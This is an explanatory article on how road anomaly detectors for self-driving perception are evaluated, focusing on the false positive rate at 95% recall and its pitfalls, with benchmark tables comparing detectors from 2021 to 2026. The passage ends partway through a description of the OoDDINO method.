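# False positive rates of road anomaly detectors at high recall

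## What the false positive rate at 95% recall measures

A road anomaly detector marks the parts of a driving image that show something the vehicle's vision system was not trained to recognise, such as a sofa on the motorway, a cow, or a tyre off a lorry. It gives every pixel an anomaly score, which rises as the pixel looks less like anything known, and flags the pixels whose score passes a threshold. With a low threshold, the detector catches nearly every anomalous pixel but also flags a good deal of ordinary road, shadow and kerb. Researchers usually measure these false alarms with FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that a detector flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Lower is better. FPR95 is easy to compute but can easily be misread, mostly because it counts pixels rather than the objects a car must brake for.

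### Why a segmentation network needs an anomaly score

Most of these detectors are built on a semantic segmentation network, which gives each pixel of an image a class label such as road, car, person or sky. As Cityscapes defines the task, segmentation does not tell individual objects apart. Cityscapes is a dataset of European street scenes, and its 19 classes are the standard list for driving networks. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels that the prediction and the true label share, divided by the number that either covers, and the results are then averaged over the classes.

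The network can only choose from a fixed list of classes. For every pixel it outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. No output stands for "none of these", so the network has to give a dog one of the labels on the list. In an example from *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a network labels a dog as road, which is about the worst label available because a car doesn't stop for road. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger labelled as a person with high confidence. That error happens to be less dangerous, because a car would brake for a person.

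The simplest anomaly score is the negative of the largest softmax probability, so a pixel scores higher when the network is less sure of its class. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the negative of the largest logit instead. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A pixel whose largest logit is 2 may match every class weakly, but the probabilities don't show this.

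Jung and colleagues also found that logits run higher for some classes than for others, so a strange object that the network labels as road can seem more familiar than a real train. To correct for this, they subtract the predicted class's mean logit and divide by its standard deviation before comparing pixels. More elaborate detectors train on pictures of foreign objects, or redraw the scene from the predicted labels and look for places where the result differs from the original image. Every method produces one number per pixel, which is all the measures below need from the detector.

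### From scores to rates

Fix a threshold, and every evaluated pixel falls into one of four piles. An anomalous pixel is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. An ordinary pixel is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) otherwise. The word "evaluated" matters, because annotators mark some pixels as void, and a detection there counts as neither right nor wrong. The basic ratios are:

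- recall, or true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of ordinary pixels that it flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged pixels that really are anomalous

Suppose an image has 2,000 anomalous pixels and 1,000,000 ordinary ones, and the detector flags 1,900 of the anomalous pixels and 10,000 of the ordinary ones. Recall is 95% and the false positive rate is only 1%, but precision is 1,900 / 11,900, or 16%, so roughly five of every six flagged pixels are ordinary.

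Average precision (AP, also reported as AuPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve) covers all thresholds at once. Going from the strictest threshold to the laxest, it weights the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th threshold. FPR95 describes a single point instead. To get it, sort all the anomalous pixels in the test set by score, from high to low, and go down the list until 95% of them lie above the line. The score at that place is the threshold, δ95. Then:

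FPR95 = ordinary evaluated pixels scoring at least δ95 / all ordinary evaluated pixels

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection in reinforcement learning, defines the threshold as the largest one that keeps recall at 95% or above. It also gives the FPR95 of a detector whose scores carry no information, which is about 95%. A reported FPR95 of 60% is poor, but still much better than chance.

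Blum and colleagues rank detectors by AP because anomalous pixels are much rarer than ordinary ones. They also report FPR95 because false positives at high recall matter for safety. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) also reports recall at the threshold where the false positive rate is 5%, for applications that can't tolerate many false alarms.

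### Where the measure came from

FPR95 comes from work on whole images, where the positives were the familiar images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents a method for getting an image classifier to reject pictures unlike its training data. On one pair of datasets, the method cut the "FPR at 95% TPR" from 34.7% to 4.3%, meaning that the detector wrongly accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. In road anomaly detection, where the anomalies are the positives, this would be a rate of missed anomalies.

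*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats anomalies as the positive class. Its false positive rate is the probability that a familiar example raises a false alarm when the detector catches a given percentage of the anomalies, and road anomaly work uses the term in this sense. The older convention is still in use, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts familiar images as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points to papers that cite one another and switch between the conventions without noting the change. One minus the figure of Liang and colleagues equals the recall at a 5% false positive rate when anomalies are the positive class. Anyone who applies a number from image classification to road scenes without checking the convention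 may mistake missed obstacles for false alarms.

Fishyscapes and the CAOS benchmark of Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues extended the measure to pixels in 2019. CAOS treats each pixel as a separate prediction. The pixels would not all fit in memory, so the CAOS team computed the measures for each image and averaged them. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) instead applies one threshold to the whole dataset. Results from the two methods aren't interchangeable. Scoring image by image uses the best threshold for each image, which makes the detector look better, but it also requires 95% recall in every image, so easy pixels in other images can't compensate for a missed obstacle.

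### The test sets

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) is the oldest of the relevant datasets. It contains 112 stereo video sequences with 37 types of small obstacle on the road, and every tenth frame is labelled, 2,104 in all. The original labels cover only the obstacles and, coarsely, the free road. They include children and bicycles as obstacles, so Chan and colleagues remove the images that contain them, keeping 1,043 of the 1,203 test images they list.

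Fishyscapes includes the datasets FS Static and FS Lost & Found. FS Static has 1,000 hidden test images, for which Blum and colleagues pasted animals, sofas, boats and other foreign objects into Cityscapes scenes. FS Lost & Found has 275 test images from the older Lost & Found dataset. They dropped the sequences whose hazards were children or bikes and labelled the background too, so a detector has to separate the obstacle from the whole street, not just the road surface.

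*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) introduced RoadAnomaly, a dataset of 60 pictures from the web that show animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans and construction equipment on or near roads. EPFL, the Swiss university that distributes the dataset, says it is meant to test driving perception in rare but safety-critical circumstances.

RoadAnomaly21 is its successor. Chan and colleagues removed weak images, corrected labels and added 68 new pictures, for a total of 100 images with 26 types of anomaly. The anomalies can appear anywhere in the image and tend to be large, making up 13.83% of all pixels.

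RoadObstacle21, from the same team, has 327 images of obstacles on the road ahead, some taken at night or in snow. The obstacles are of 31 types, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and make up 0.12% of the pixels. Everything outside the road is void.

Because of that gap in size, the same FPR95 can correspond to very different precision. Based on the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues list, a detector with an FPR95 of 1% on both 2021 sets would have a precision at 95% recall of about 94% on RoadAnomaly21 and about 23% on RoadObstacle21. The obstacle set has far more ordinary road per obstacle pixel, so false positives from 1% of that road outnumber the true detections. AP also depends on this imbalance, and random scores would give an AP of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

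### What a low rate can hide

Suppose a test set contains two obstacles, a large one of 9,500 pixels and a small one of 500. A detector that flags all of the large obstacle and none of the small one has caught 9,500 of 10,000 anomalous pixels, which is 95% recall. If it flags no ordinary pixels at that threshold, its FPR95 is zero, the best possible score, even though it missed the small obstacle entirely. That obstacle covers a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels and might be a distant tyre, which is when a warning would be most useful. Chan and colleagues warn that pixel measures may neglect small anomalies. Objects in their own anomaly set range from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so one animal close to the camera can count as much as eighty small ones.

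A slight change in the obstacle sizes can cause the opposite problem. With obstacles of 9,000 and 1,000 pixels, detecting all of the large one gives only 90% recall, so the threshold has to fall until the detector also flags half of the small one. If the network scores the small obstacle like asphalt, the threshold falls to the level of asphalt, and FPR95 for the same detector can jump from nearly zero to most of the road.

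The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* shows scenes from Indian roads where a detector, with its threshold set at 95% recall, flagged most of the image and still missed all or part of an anomaly. On those roads, two detectors trained on Cityscapes reached 80% recall with a false positive rate of 15% or less, but recall then stopped improving until the false positive rate hit a critical point. A high FPR95 may therefore be due more to a few objects that are very hard to detect than to a general tendency to raise false alarms, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

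Finding the threshold δ95 requires knowing which pixels are anomalous, which is possible on a benchmark because people have labelled the test images. A vehicle on the road has no such labels, so its makers must set a threshold beforehand, using images they do have, and accept whatever recall and false positive rate follow. FPR95 also depends only on the order of the scores. If snowfall raised every score by the same amount, FPR95 on a test set of only snowy images would not change, but a car with a threshold set in summer would flag far more of the road. FPR95 is good evidence of how well a detector separates anomalous pixels from ordinary ones, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform at a preset threshold in a new place.

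Pixels in void regions are excluded from evaluation, so false alarms there do not count. On RoadObstacle21, only about 39% of the pixels are evaluated, all of them road or obstacle. A detector could flag every building, tree and parked car beyond the road's edge and still have an FPR95 of zero. This is defensible because a car needs to stop for things in its path, not for buildings beside the road. But it assumes that another part of the car has already found the road's edge, which human annotators marked for the benchmark. RoadAnomaly21 evaluates nearly the whole scene, but Chan and colleagues still exclude street lights, mountains, water and ambiguous cases, some of which presumably tend to cause false alarms. The evaluated region can vary even within one dataset. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* scored Lost and Found once on the whole image, minus the recording car, and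 once on the road only. An FPR95 from a road-only test and one from a full-scene test are close to being different quantities.

Finally, the rate pools ordinary pixels over all images, so it does not depend on how the false positives are arranged. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) gives the resolution of RoadObstacle21 as 1920×1080, which leaves roughly 810,000 ordinary road pixels in an average image. A false positive rate of 1% is therefore about 8,100 wrongly flagged pixels per image. These could form a square patch in the middle of the lane, 90 pixels on a side, a thin line along the kerb, or thousands of isolated specks that a simple filter would erase. The detector could also reach about 1% by flagging the entire road in three of the 327 images and leaving the other 324 clean. FPR95 is about the same in all these cases, although a braking system would behave very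 differently in each.

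## Eleven detectors compared in 2021

Chan and colleagues presented the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, with results for eleven detectors. The best detector of 2021 had an FPR95 of 15.0% on the benchmark's anomaly track and 0.8% on its obstacle track, while *LARAD* (2026) reports 2.51% and 0.07%. The 2021 tables are still useful because they give both pixel rates and object counts for very different kinds of detector, all run on the same images.

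### How the detectors make their scores

All eleven detectors build on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, and three come from image classification. Maximum softmax scores a pixel by one minus its largest class probability. ODIN (Liang et al.) computes the same score after dividing the logits by a constant and shifting every input pixel slightly in the direction that raises the largest class probability. Mahalanobis measures the distance from the network's internal features at a pixel to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of that class's features.

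MC dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and scores each pixel by how much the outputs differ. The ensemble instead compares the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights.

Embedding density fits a probability distribution to the network's features for Cityscapes images and gives high scores to features that are improbable under it. The void classifier adds one output, trained on the regions that Cityscapes annotators marked as void, and uses the probability of that output as the score. Maximized entropy retrains the network with everyday photographs from the COCO dataset so that it spreads its probability evenly over the classes for foreign objects. Its score is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal.

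Image resynthesis redraws the scene from the predicted labels, and a discrepancy network scores each pixel for meaningful differences from the original. SynBoost gives the discrepancy network extra inputs that show where the segmentation was uncertain. Road inpainting erases patches of road, fills them in from their surroundings and compares the result with the original image. It works only on the road, so it has no result on the anomaly track.

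Average precision and FPR95, in percent, came out like this:

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 AP | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AP | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 71.7 | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 87.0 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| MC dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 50.6 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 1.1 | 77.2 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 63.5 | 9.2 | 41.5 |
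| Embedding density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 | 46.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| Road inpainting | – | – | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9 | 70.3 | 3.1 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |

Maximized entropy has the best AP and FPR95 on both tracks. The ensemble is barely better than chance on RoadAnomaly21. A higher AP doesn't always come with a lower FPR95. On RoadAnomaly21, SynBoost has a slightly higher AP than image resynthesis but more than twice its FPR95. SynBoost evidently ranks the easier anomalous pixels well but does badly on the last few percent needed to reach 95% recall, which raises its FPR95.

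The detectors run on different segmentation networks, so the table compares networks as well as scoring methods. MC dropout, the void classifier and embedding density, which all do badly on RoadObstacle21, share a network with an mIoU of 80.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. Maximum softmax, ODIN, Mahalanobis and SynBoost use one with 90.3%. The weaker network may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, since image resynthesis did well with a network at 79.9%.

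### Whole scenes and bare road

All ten detectors that ran on both tracks have a lower FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 than on RoadAnomaly21. Maximum softmax, for example, drops from 72.0% to 16.6%. Much of the difference probably comes from which pixels count as ordinary. On RoadAnomaly21 they include buildings, fences, trees, pedestrians and the edges between them. Jung and colleagues found that at 95% recall, maximum softmax flags many pixels where the network has low confidence, such as boundary pixels. RoadObstacle21 evaluates only the road, which leaves out most of these edges.

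Laskar and colleagues scored the same detectors on the whole scene and on only the road and the anomalies, using the Indian street scenes of their own dataset. With training on Cityscapes only, PixOOD's FPR95 fell from 73.7% on the whole scene to 5.1% on the road and anomalies, and DaCUP's fell from 50.7% to 9.2%. But the rate for RbA, in the version that trains without foreign objects, rose from 97.3% to 99.1%. RbA misses some anomalies so thoroughly that reaching 95% recall means flagging nearly everything, including the road, and leaving out the rest of the street lowers the rate only if a detector can distinguish anomalies from the road.

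The false positive rates and the ranking of detectors also depend on the test images. Chan and colleagues ran their detectors on the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found too, where the evaluation covers the whole scene, as it does in RoadAnomaly21. Lost & Found shows German streets recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes, while the pictures in RoadAnomaly21 come from the web and from all over the world. The FPR95 of Mahalanobis was 8.7% on the Fishyscapes images and 87.0% on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 37.7% and 15.0% for maximized entropy.

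The kind of anomaly also affects the false positive rate. For maximized entropy, FPR95 was 7.2% on the 59 RoadAnomaly21 images whose only anomalies are animals, and 17.8% on the 23 with only unusual vehicles, such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages. A rickshaw presumably looks more like the cars and bicycles in Cityscapes than a cow does. This resemblance should matter less on RoadObstacle21, because road surrounds every obstacle and the detector only has to separate the two. However, Chan and colleagues blame the obstacle track's varied road surfaces for the poor results of embedding density and Mahalanobis there. They also excluded another 85 images, taken at night or in extreme weather, from the results because these scenes are so far from the training data.

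### Precision at 95% recall

The lower rates on the obstacle track don't mean that a flagged pixel is more likely to be an obstacle. To check this, one needs only FPR95 and the shares of anomalous and ordinary pixels in each dataset, which Chan and colleagues publish. Call these shares a and n. At the 95% threshold, the detector correctly flags 0.95 × a of all pixels and wrongly flags FPR95 × n, so

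precision at 95% recall = 0.95a / (0.95a + FPR95 × n)

On RoadAnomaly21, a is 13.83% and n is 82.17%, and the remaining 4% of pixels are void. For maximized entropy, with an FPR95 of 15.0%:

- correctly flagged: 0.95 × 13.83% = 13.14% of all pixels
- wrongly flagged: 0.150 × 82.17% = 12.33% of all pixels
- precision: 13.14 / (13.14 + 12.33) = 0.516, or about 52%

On RoadObstacle21, a is 0.12% and n is 39.08%, with everything else void. The FPR95 of the same detector is 0.8%:

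- correctly flagged: 0.95 × 0.12% = 0.114% of all pixels
- wrongly flagged: 0.008 × 39.08% = 0.313% of all pixels
- precision: 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.313) = 0.267, or about 27%

So the far lower false positive rate goes with the lower precision. FPR95 is about 19 times lower on the obstacle track, but there are 326 ordinary pixels for every obstacle pixel, compared with 5.9 for every anomalous pixel on the other track. That is 55 times as many, which more than cancels the improvement. For each correctly flagged pixel, the detector wrongly flags 0.94 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and 2.7 on RoadObstacle21. To reach 52% precision on the obstacle track, its FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.27%. (The published figures are rounded, which matters for numbers as small as 0.12% and 0.8%. The true precision on RoadObstacle21 could be anywhere from 25% to 29%.)

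The same calculation gives much lower precision for the other detectors. At 95% recall, maximum softmax has a precision of 18% on RoadAnomaly21 and 1.7% on RoadObstacle21, the ensemble has 15% and 0.4%, and image resynthesis has 38% and 5.8%. Although image resynthesis has an FPR95 of only 4.7% on RoadObstacle21, about 16 of every 17 pixels it flags at that threshold are ordinary road.

AP does not show this for maximized entropy, which scores almost the same on both tracks (85.5% and 85.1%). A steep loss of precision at the highest recall levels has little effect on the average.

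### Counting components at another threshold

Pixel precision does not measure how many separate alarms a detector raises. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) notes that any real use of a detector requires choosing a threshold, and therefore relies mainly on the benchmark's component measures. Chan and colleagues compute these measures by setting a threshold for each detector, grouping the flagged pixels into connected components and comparing these with the labelled objects.

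This threshold is the one that gives the best pixel F1 score, not the one that gives 95% recall. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). For maximized entropy on RoadObstacle21, the best F1 is 79.6%. At 95% recall, with a precision of 27%, F1 would be only 42%. At the best F1, false positives and false negatives together amount to 0.51 times the true positives. The true positives can't exceed 0.12% of all pixels, so the false positives are at most 0.06% of all pixels, or 0.16% of the road, which is no more than a fifth of the detector's FPR95.

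After thresholding, the benchmark discards components smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 on the anomaly track. A labelled obstacle counts as a miss (FN) if its overlap with the flagged area, measured by a variant of intersection over union, is no greater than a cut-off. A flagged component counts as a false positive (FP) if the share of it that lies on labelled obstacles is no greater than the same cut-off. Some false positives therefore touch an obstacle but extend far beyond it. The component F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP), with all three terms counted in components. The benchmark averages this score over cut-offs from 25% to 75%.

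With the 25% cut-off for the misses and false components, and the average for F1, six of the detectors did as follows on RoadObstacle21, which has 388 labelled obstacles in 327 images:

| Detector | FPR95 (%) | Missed obstacles | False components | Component F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | 46.4 | 145 | 10,972 | 2.4 |
| Road inpainting | 47.1 | 79 | 580 | 40.2 |
| Void classifier | 41.5 | 350 | 350 | 5.9 |
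| Image resynthesis | 4.7 | 286 | 743 | 9.5 |
| SynBoost | 3.1 | 133 | 352 | 40.4 |
| Maximized entropy | 0.8 | 136 | 151 | 54.2 |

Maximized entropy produced 151 false components, roughly one per two images, and missed about a third of the obstacles. Embedding density produced 10,972, about 34 per image, while road inpainting produced 580 with nearly the same FPR95. Image resynthesis produced more false components than road inpainting, although its FPR95 is ten times lower. The void classifier produced a moderate 350, but it found only 38 of the 388 obstacles.

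These counts also depend heavily on the size filter. Chan and colleagues give unfiltered results for the 50% cut-off. Removing the filter there raises the number of false components from 158 to 758 for maximized entropy and from 11,037 to 33,598 for embedding density. The filter had little effect on the number of missed obstacles. Maximized entropy missed 177 at that cut-off with or without it, and road inpainting missed 131 with it and 127 without. But the benchmark team chose the minimum sizes from the smallest labelled objects, and chose each detector's threshold using the test labels. A carmaker would have to fix both in advance, so its results would probably be worse than the published ones.

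### Road inpainting and SynBoost

In the table, road inpainting and SynBoost have almost the same component F1 score, at 40.2% and 40.4%, but their FPR95 values are 47.1% and 3.1%. *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2022) lists later benchmark F1 scores for the two that are still close, at 36.0% and 37.6%.

The near tie in F1 doesn't mean that the two make the same mistakes. At the 50% cut-off, road inpainting finds 257 obstacles and has 586 false components, while SynBoost finds 203 and has 363. The F1 scores at this cut-off are:

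- road inpainting: 2 × 257 / (2 × 257 + 131 + 586) = 41.8%
- SynBoost: 2 × 203 / (2 × 203 + 185 + 363) = 42.6%

Road inpainting finds 54 more obstacles but also produces 223 more false components, and the two differences roughly offset each other in F1. Someone who cares most about missed obstacles might well prefer it, even though its FPR95 is fifteen times as high.

Despite working this well, the detector has to flag almost half the road to reach 95% recall, probably because it scores a small share of the obstacle pixels no higher than ordinary road. Detecting enough of those pixels means lowering the threshold to the scores of ordinary road, as in the earlier example of one large and one small obstacle.

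At 1920×1080 pixels per image, the 327 images contain about 814,000 obstacle pixels, and a detector with 95% recall misses about 41,000 of them. The largest obstacle has 77,435 pixels, so a detector that missed only that obstacle would have a recall of about 90%. A detector could miss 200 obstacles of 200 pixels each and still reach 95% recall.

An experiment on other images supports this explanation. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (Lis, Honari and colleagues, 2020), which introduced road inpainting, tested the method on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test set. FPR95 was 1.0% when human annotators marked the road area and 99.1% when a segmentation network predicted it, although AP fell only from 91.3% to 84.8%. The method multiplies its score by zero outside the road area. If the segmentation network leaves an obstacle outside that area, as it did with one lying near a car's shadow,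 every pixel of the obstacle scores zero. When such pixels make up more than 5% of all obstacle pixels, the threshold has to fall to zero to reach 95% recall, and practically the whole road is flagged. On the validation images, where the predicted road area evidently covered enough of the obstacles, FPR95 was 3.1%.

Similar results appear elsewhere in the benchmark. On the 30 validation images of RoadObstacle21, road inpainting had an AP of 90.4% and an FPR95 of 98.9%. Its component F1 was 61.6%, just behind that of maximized entropy. On Lost and Found, road inpainting had a higher FPR95 than SynBoost (35.7% against 4.6%) but also a higher component F1 (56.9% against 53.0%).

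This explanation is an inference for the 47.1% on the RoadObstacle21 test images, because Chan and colleagues did not compare predicted and annotated road areas there. It also fits imperfectly, since a threshold of zero should flag nearly all of the road, not half. The pixels that set the threshold may instead have been inside the road area and scored about the same as typical asphalt.

Lis and colleagues argue that obstacles outside the predicted road pose no danger, because the car plans its path only within that area. This is reasonable if the path planner uses the same predicted area as the detector. If the planner uses a different one, the car could drive towards an obstacle that the detector had scored as zero. The rates of 99.1% and 47.1% are poor measures of how often road inpainting would raise a false alarm in use, because nobody would run it at a threshold that flags half the road.

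## Reported rates from 2023 to 2026

The reported FPR95 of the best detectors from 2025 and 2026 is roughly 1% to 5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.05% to 0.1% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 15.0% and 0.8% for the best detector of 2021. The improvement is much less consistent on other test sets, and some of the newest detectors do worse than one from 2022 on small obstacles in street scenes.

Six detectors cover most of this period. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) introduced Mask2Anomaly, which classifies whole regions instead of single pixels. UNO (2024) adds a learned class for foreign objects. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines an object detector with an existing pixel detector. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) uses a small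 classifier trained to estimate a likelihood ratio. *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation* (Song and Lee, 2025) presents a detector trained with words for objects that are not in Cityscapes. *LARAD* (July 2026) is the newest.

This is the FPR95 of each, in percent, with two older detectors for comparison:

| Detector | Year | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | FS Lost & Found | FS Static | RoadAnomaly |
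|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 2021 | 15.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 8.6 | 31.8 |
| DenseHybrid | 2022 | 9.8 | 0.24 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 64.0 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | 14.6 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 13.5 |
| UNO | 2024 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
| OoDDINO with RPL | 2025 | 7.8 | 0.06 | 0.06 (v) | 0.27 (v) | 4.8 |
| OoDDINO with RbA | 2025 | 7.7 | 0.05 | – | – | 2.1 |
| Hölle and colleagues | 2025 | 5.8 | 0.19 | – | 0.49 (v) | 4.8 |
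| Song and Lee | 2025 | 1.1 | 1.78 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| LARAD | 2026 | 2.5 | 0.07 | 11.6 | 0.04 | 4.0 |

Each figure since 2023 comes from the detector's own developers. Rai and colleagues reported the figures for DenseHybrid, a pixel detector, and the last three for maximized entropy. A "v" marks results on validation images, which developers can also use to tune their settings. OoDDINO appears twice because Liu and colleagues added it to two detectors from 2023, RPL and RbA.

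Rates have not fallen steadily on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which has small obstacles in full street scenes. LARAD and the detector of Song and Lee have rates of 11.6% and 15.0% there, about three to four times that of DenseHybrid. *LARAD* attributes its weak result to the detector's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. The detector's rate on FS Static is almost zero. FS Static is probably the easiest of the five sets for most of these detectors, because they train on pasted objects like those in it.

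A detector's false positive rate can differ greatly between two similar test sets. In LARAD's comparison, PixOOD has an FPR95 of 4.3% on RoadAnomaly and 54.3% on RoadAnomaly21, although the second dataset was developed from the first.

### Mask2Anomaly

Most of the 2021 detectors score each pixel separately. Rai and colleagues argue that this makes the scores noisy and causes many false positives, and they built Mask2Anomaly on a segmentation network that works differently. The network, Mask2Former, proposes 100 masks for an image. A mask is a soft outline of a region, with a membership value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and each mask gets one set of class probabilities. To score a pixel, Mask2Anomaly:

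1. multiplies the pixel's membership in each mask by that mask's probability for each class
2. adds up the products over all masks, which gives one total per class
3. subtracts the largest total from 1

As a formula, with mᵢ(x) for the membership of pixel x in mask i and pᵢ(k) for that mask's probability of class k:

score(x) = 1 − maxₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(k) × mᵢ(x)

If a pixel has a membership of 0.95 in a mask that is 98% likely to be road, and none in any other mask, its score is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.07. If a crate on the road has its own mask, and that mask's most likely class is car at 30%, a pixel with the same membership in it scores about 0.72. The crate's other pixels score about the same because they share the mask's class probabilities, so the detector tends to flag the whole crate.

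With the original Mask2Former, this score gives an FPR95 of 89.4% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Three changes reduce it to 9.5%. The first is to attention, the step in which the network gathers information from the image to update a mask. Mask2Former uses only pixels already inside the mask, and Rai and colleagues found that this can make it miss anomalies in the background. Mask2Anomaly also uses the pixels outside the mask.

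The second change is extra training on Cityscapes images with COCO objects pasted in. This training lowers the scores of pixels from known classes and raises those of the pasted objects, so that a wide margin separates them.

The third is a filter that Rai and colleagues call the refinement mask. It sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network predicts a background class other than road, such as sky, building or vegetation. They reason that unknown objects are countable things and often lie on the road. Adding the filter as the last step cut FPR95 from 24.1% to 9.5%, while AP hardly changed.

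The filter can also erase real anomalies. If the network classifies a fallen branch as vegetation, the branch scores zero, just as an obstacle outside the predicted road does in road inpainting. In experiments by Rai and colleagues, FPR95 was 26.0% with only the change to attention. Adding the filter, still without training on pasted objects, raised FPR95 to 87.1%, even though AP rose from 32.4% to 35.1%. The filter had probably zeroed more than 5% of the anomalous pixels, with the same effect on the threshold as in road inpainting.

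Rai and colleagues report that Mask2Anomaly reduces the false positive rate by 60% on average compared with DenseHybrid. Over the five test sets, FPR95 averages 16.8% for DenseHybrid and 6.7% for Mask2Anomaly. But practically all of this gain comes from RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images, where the rate fell from 64.0% to 13.5%. Over the other four sets, both detectors average 5.0%, because Mask2Anomaly did better on FS Static and worse on RoadAnomaly21 by similar amounts.

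The object-level results are better evidence that it raises fewer false alarms. Its component F1 was 48.6% on RoadAnomaly21 and 69.8% on RoadObstacle21, compared with 31.1% and 50.7% for DenseHybrid.

### UNO

UNO also uses Mask2Former's masks, but adds a class for foreign objects. Mask2Former's existing "no object" output can't serve as the outlier class because it is for unneeded masks, which turn up in every ordinary image. UNO therefore has the 19 Cityscapes classes, an outlier class and "no object". To train the outlier class, UNO's developers pasted objects from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, into driving images.

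The detector then gives each mask an anomaly score, which is the sum of its uncertainty and its negative objectness. The uncertainty is the negative of the largest probability among the known classes, and the negative objectness is the probability of the outlier class. To score a pixel, the detector multiplies each mask's score by the pixel's membership in that mask and adds the results.

Here are three invented masks to show why both numbers help:

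| Region | Largest known-class probability | Outlier probability | Mask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.97 |
| Object like those pasted in training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Object unlike anything in training | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The last object gets only 0.20 from the outlier class, but the network's prediction among the known classes is also uncertain, so the object's score is still far above the road's.

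The two scores also produce different false positives. Uncertainty tends to be high along the borders of known classes, while the outlier class flags some known objects. A low value from one often cancels a false alarm from the other. On RoadAnomaly, FPR95 is 8.0% with uncertainty alone, 19.8% with the outlier class alone, and 7.4% with their sum. The sum improves AP more, to 88.5%, from 66.2% with uncertainty alone and 80.4% with the outlier class alone.

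The choice of training objects greatly affects the false positive rate for small obstacles. Another version of UNO was trained with artificial outliers from a generative network instead of real pasted objects. Its rate on RoadAnomaly21 was 2.3%, almost as good as that of the version with real objects. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found its rate was 55.1%, compared with 2.7% for the version with real objects. Hölle and colleagues warn that mask-based detectors can miss small foreign objects and can also wrongly flag entire regions. Missed small objects would explain the high rate on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

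### OoDDINO

A single threshold for the whole image forces a compromise between flagging background and missing parts of the anomaly. Liu and colleagues instead use one threshold inside regions that seem to contain a foreign object and another outside them. OoDDINO works as follows:

1. An existing detector, RPL or RbA, gives every pixel an anomaly score. Liu and colleagues leave this detector unchanged.
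2. Grounding DINO, an object detector that can find things outside a fixed list of classes, draws boxes around candidate objects. It sees the image together with a segmentation of it and two maps of how uncertain the segmentation is.
3. The system rescales the scores inside and outside the boxes separately, relative to the average score in each area.
4. Two small networks choose a threshold for each area, and the system flags the pixels that pass the threshold for their own area.

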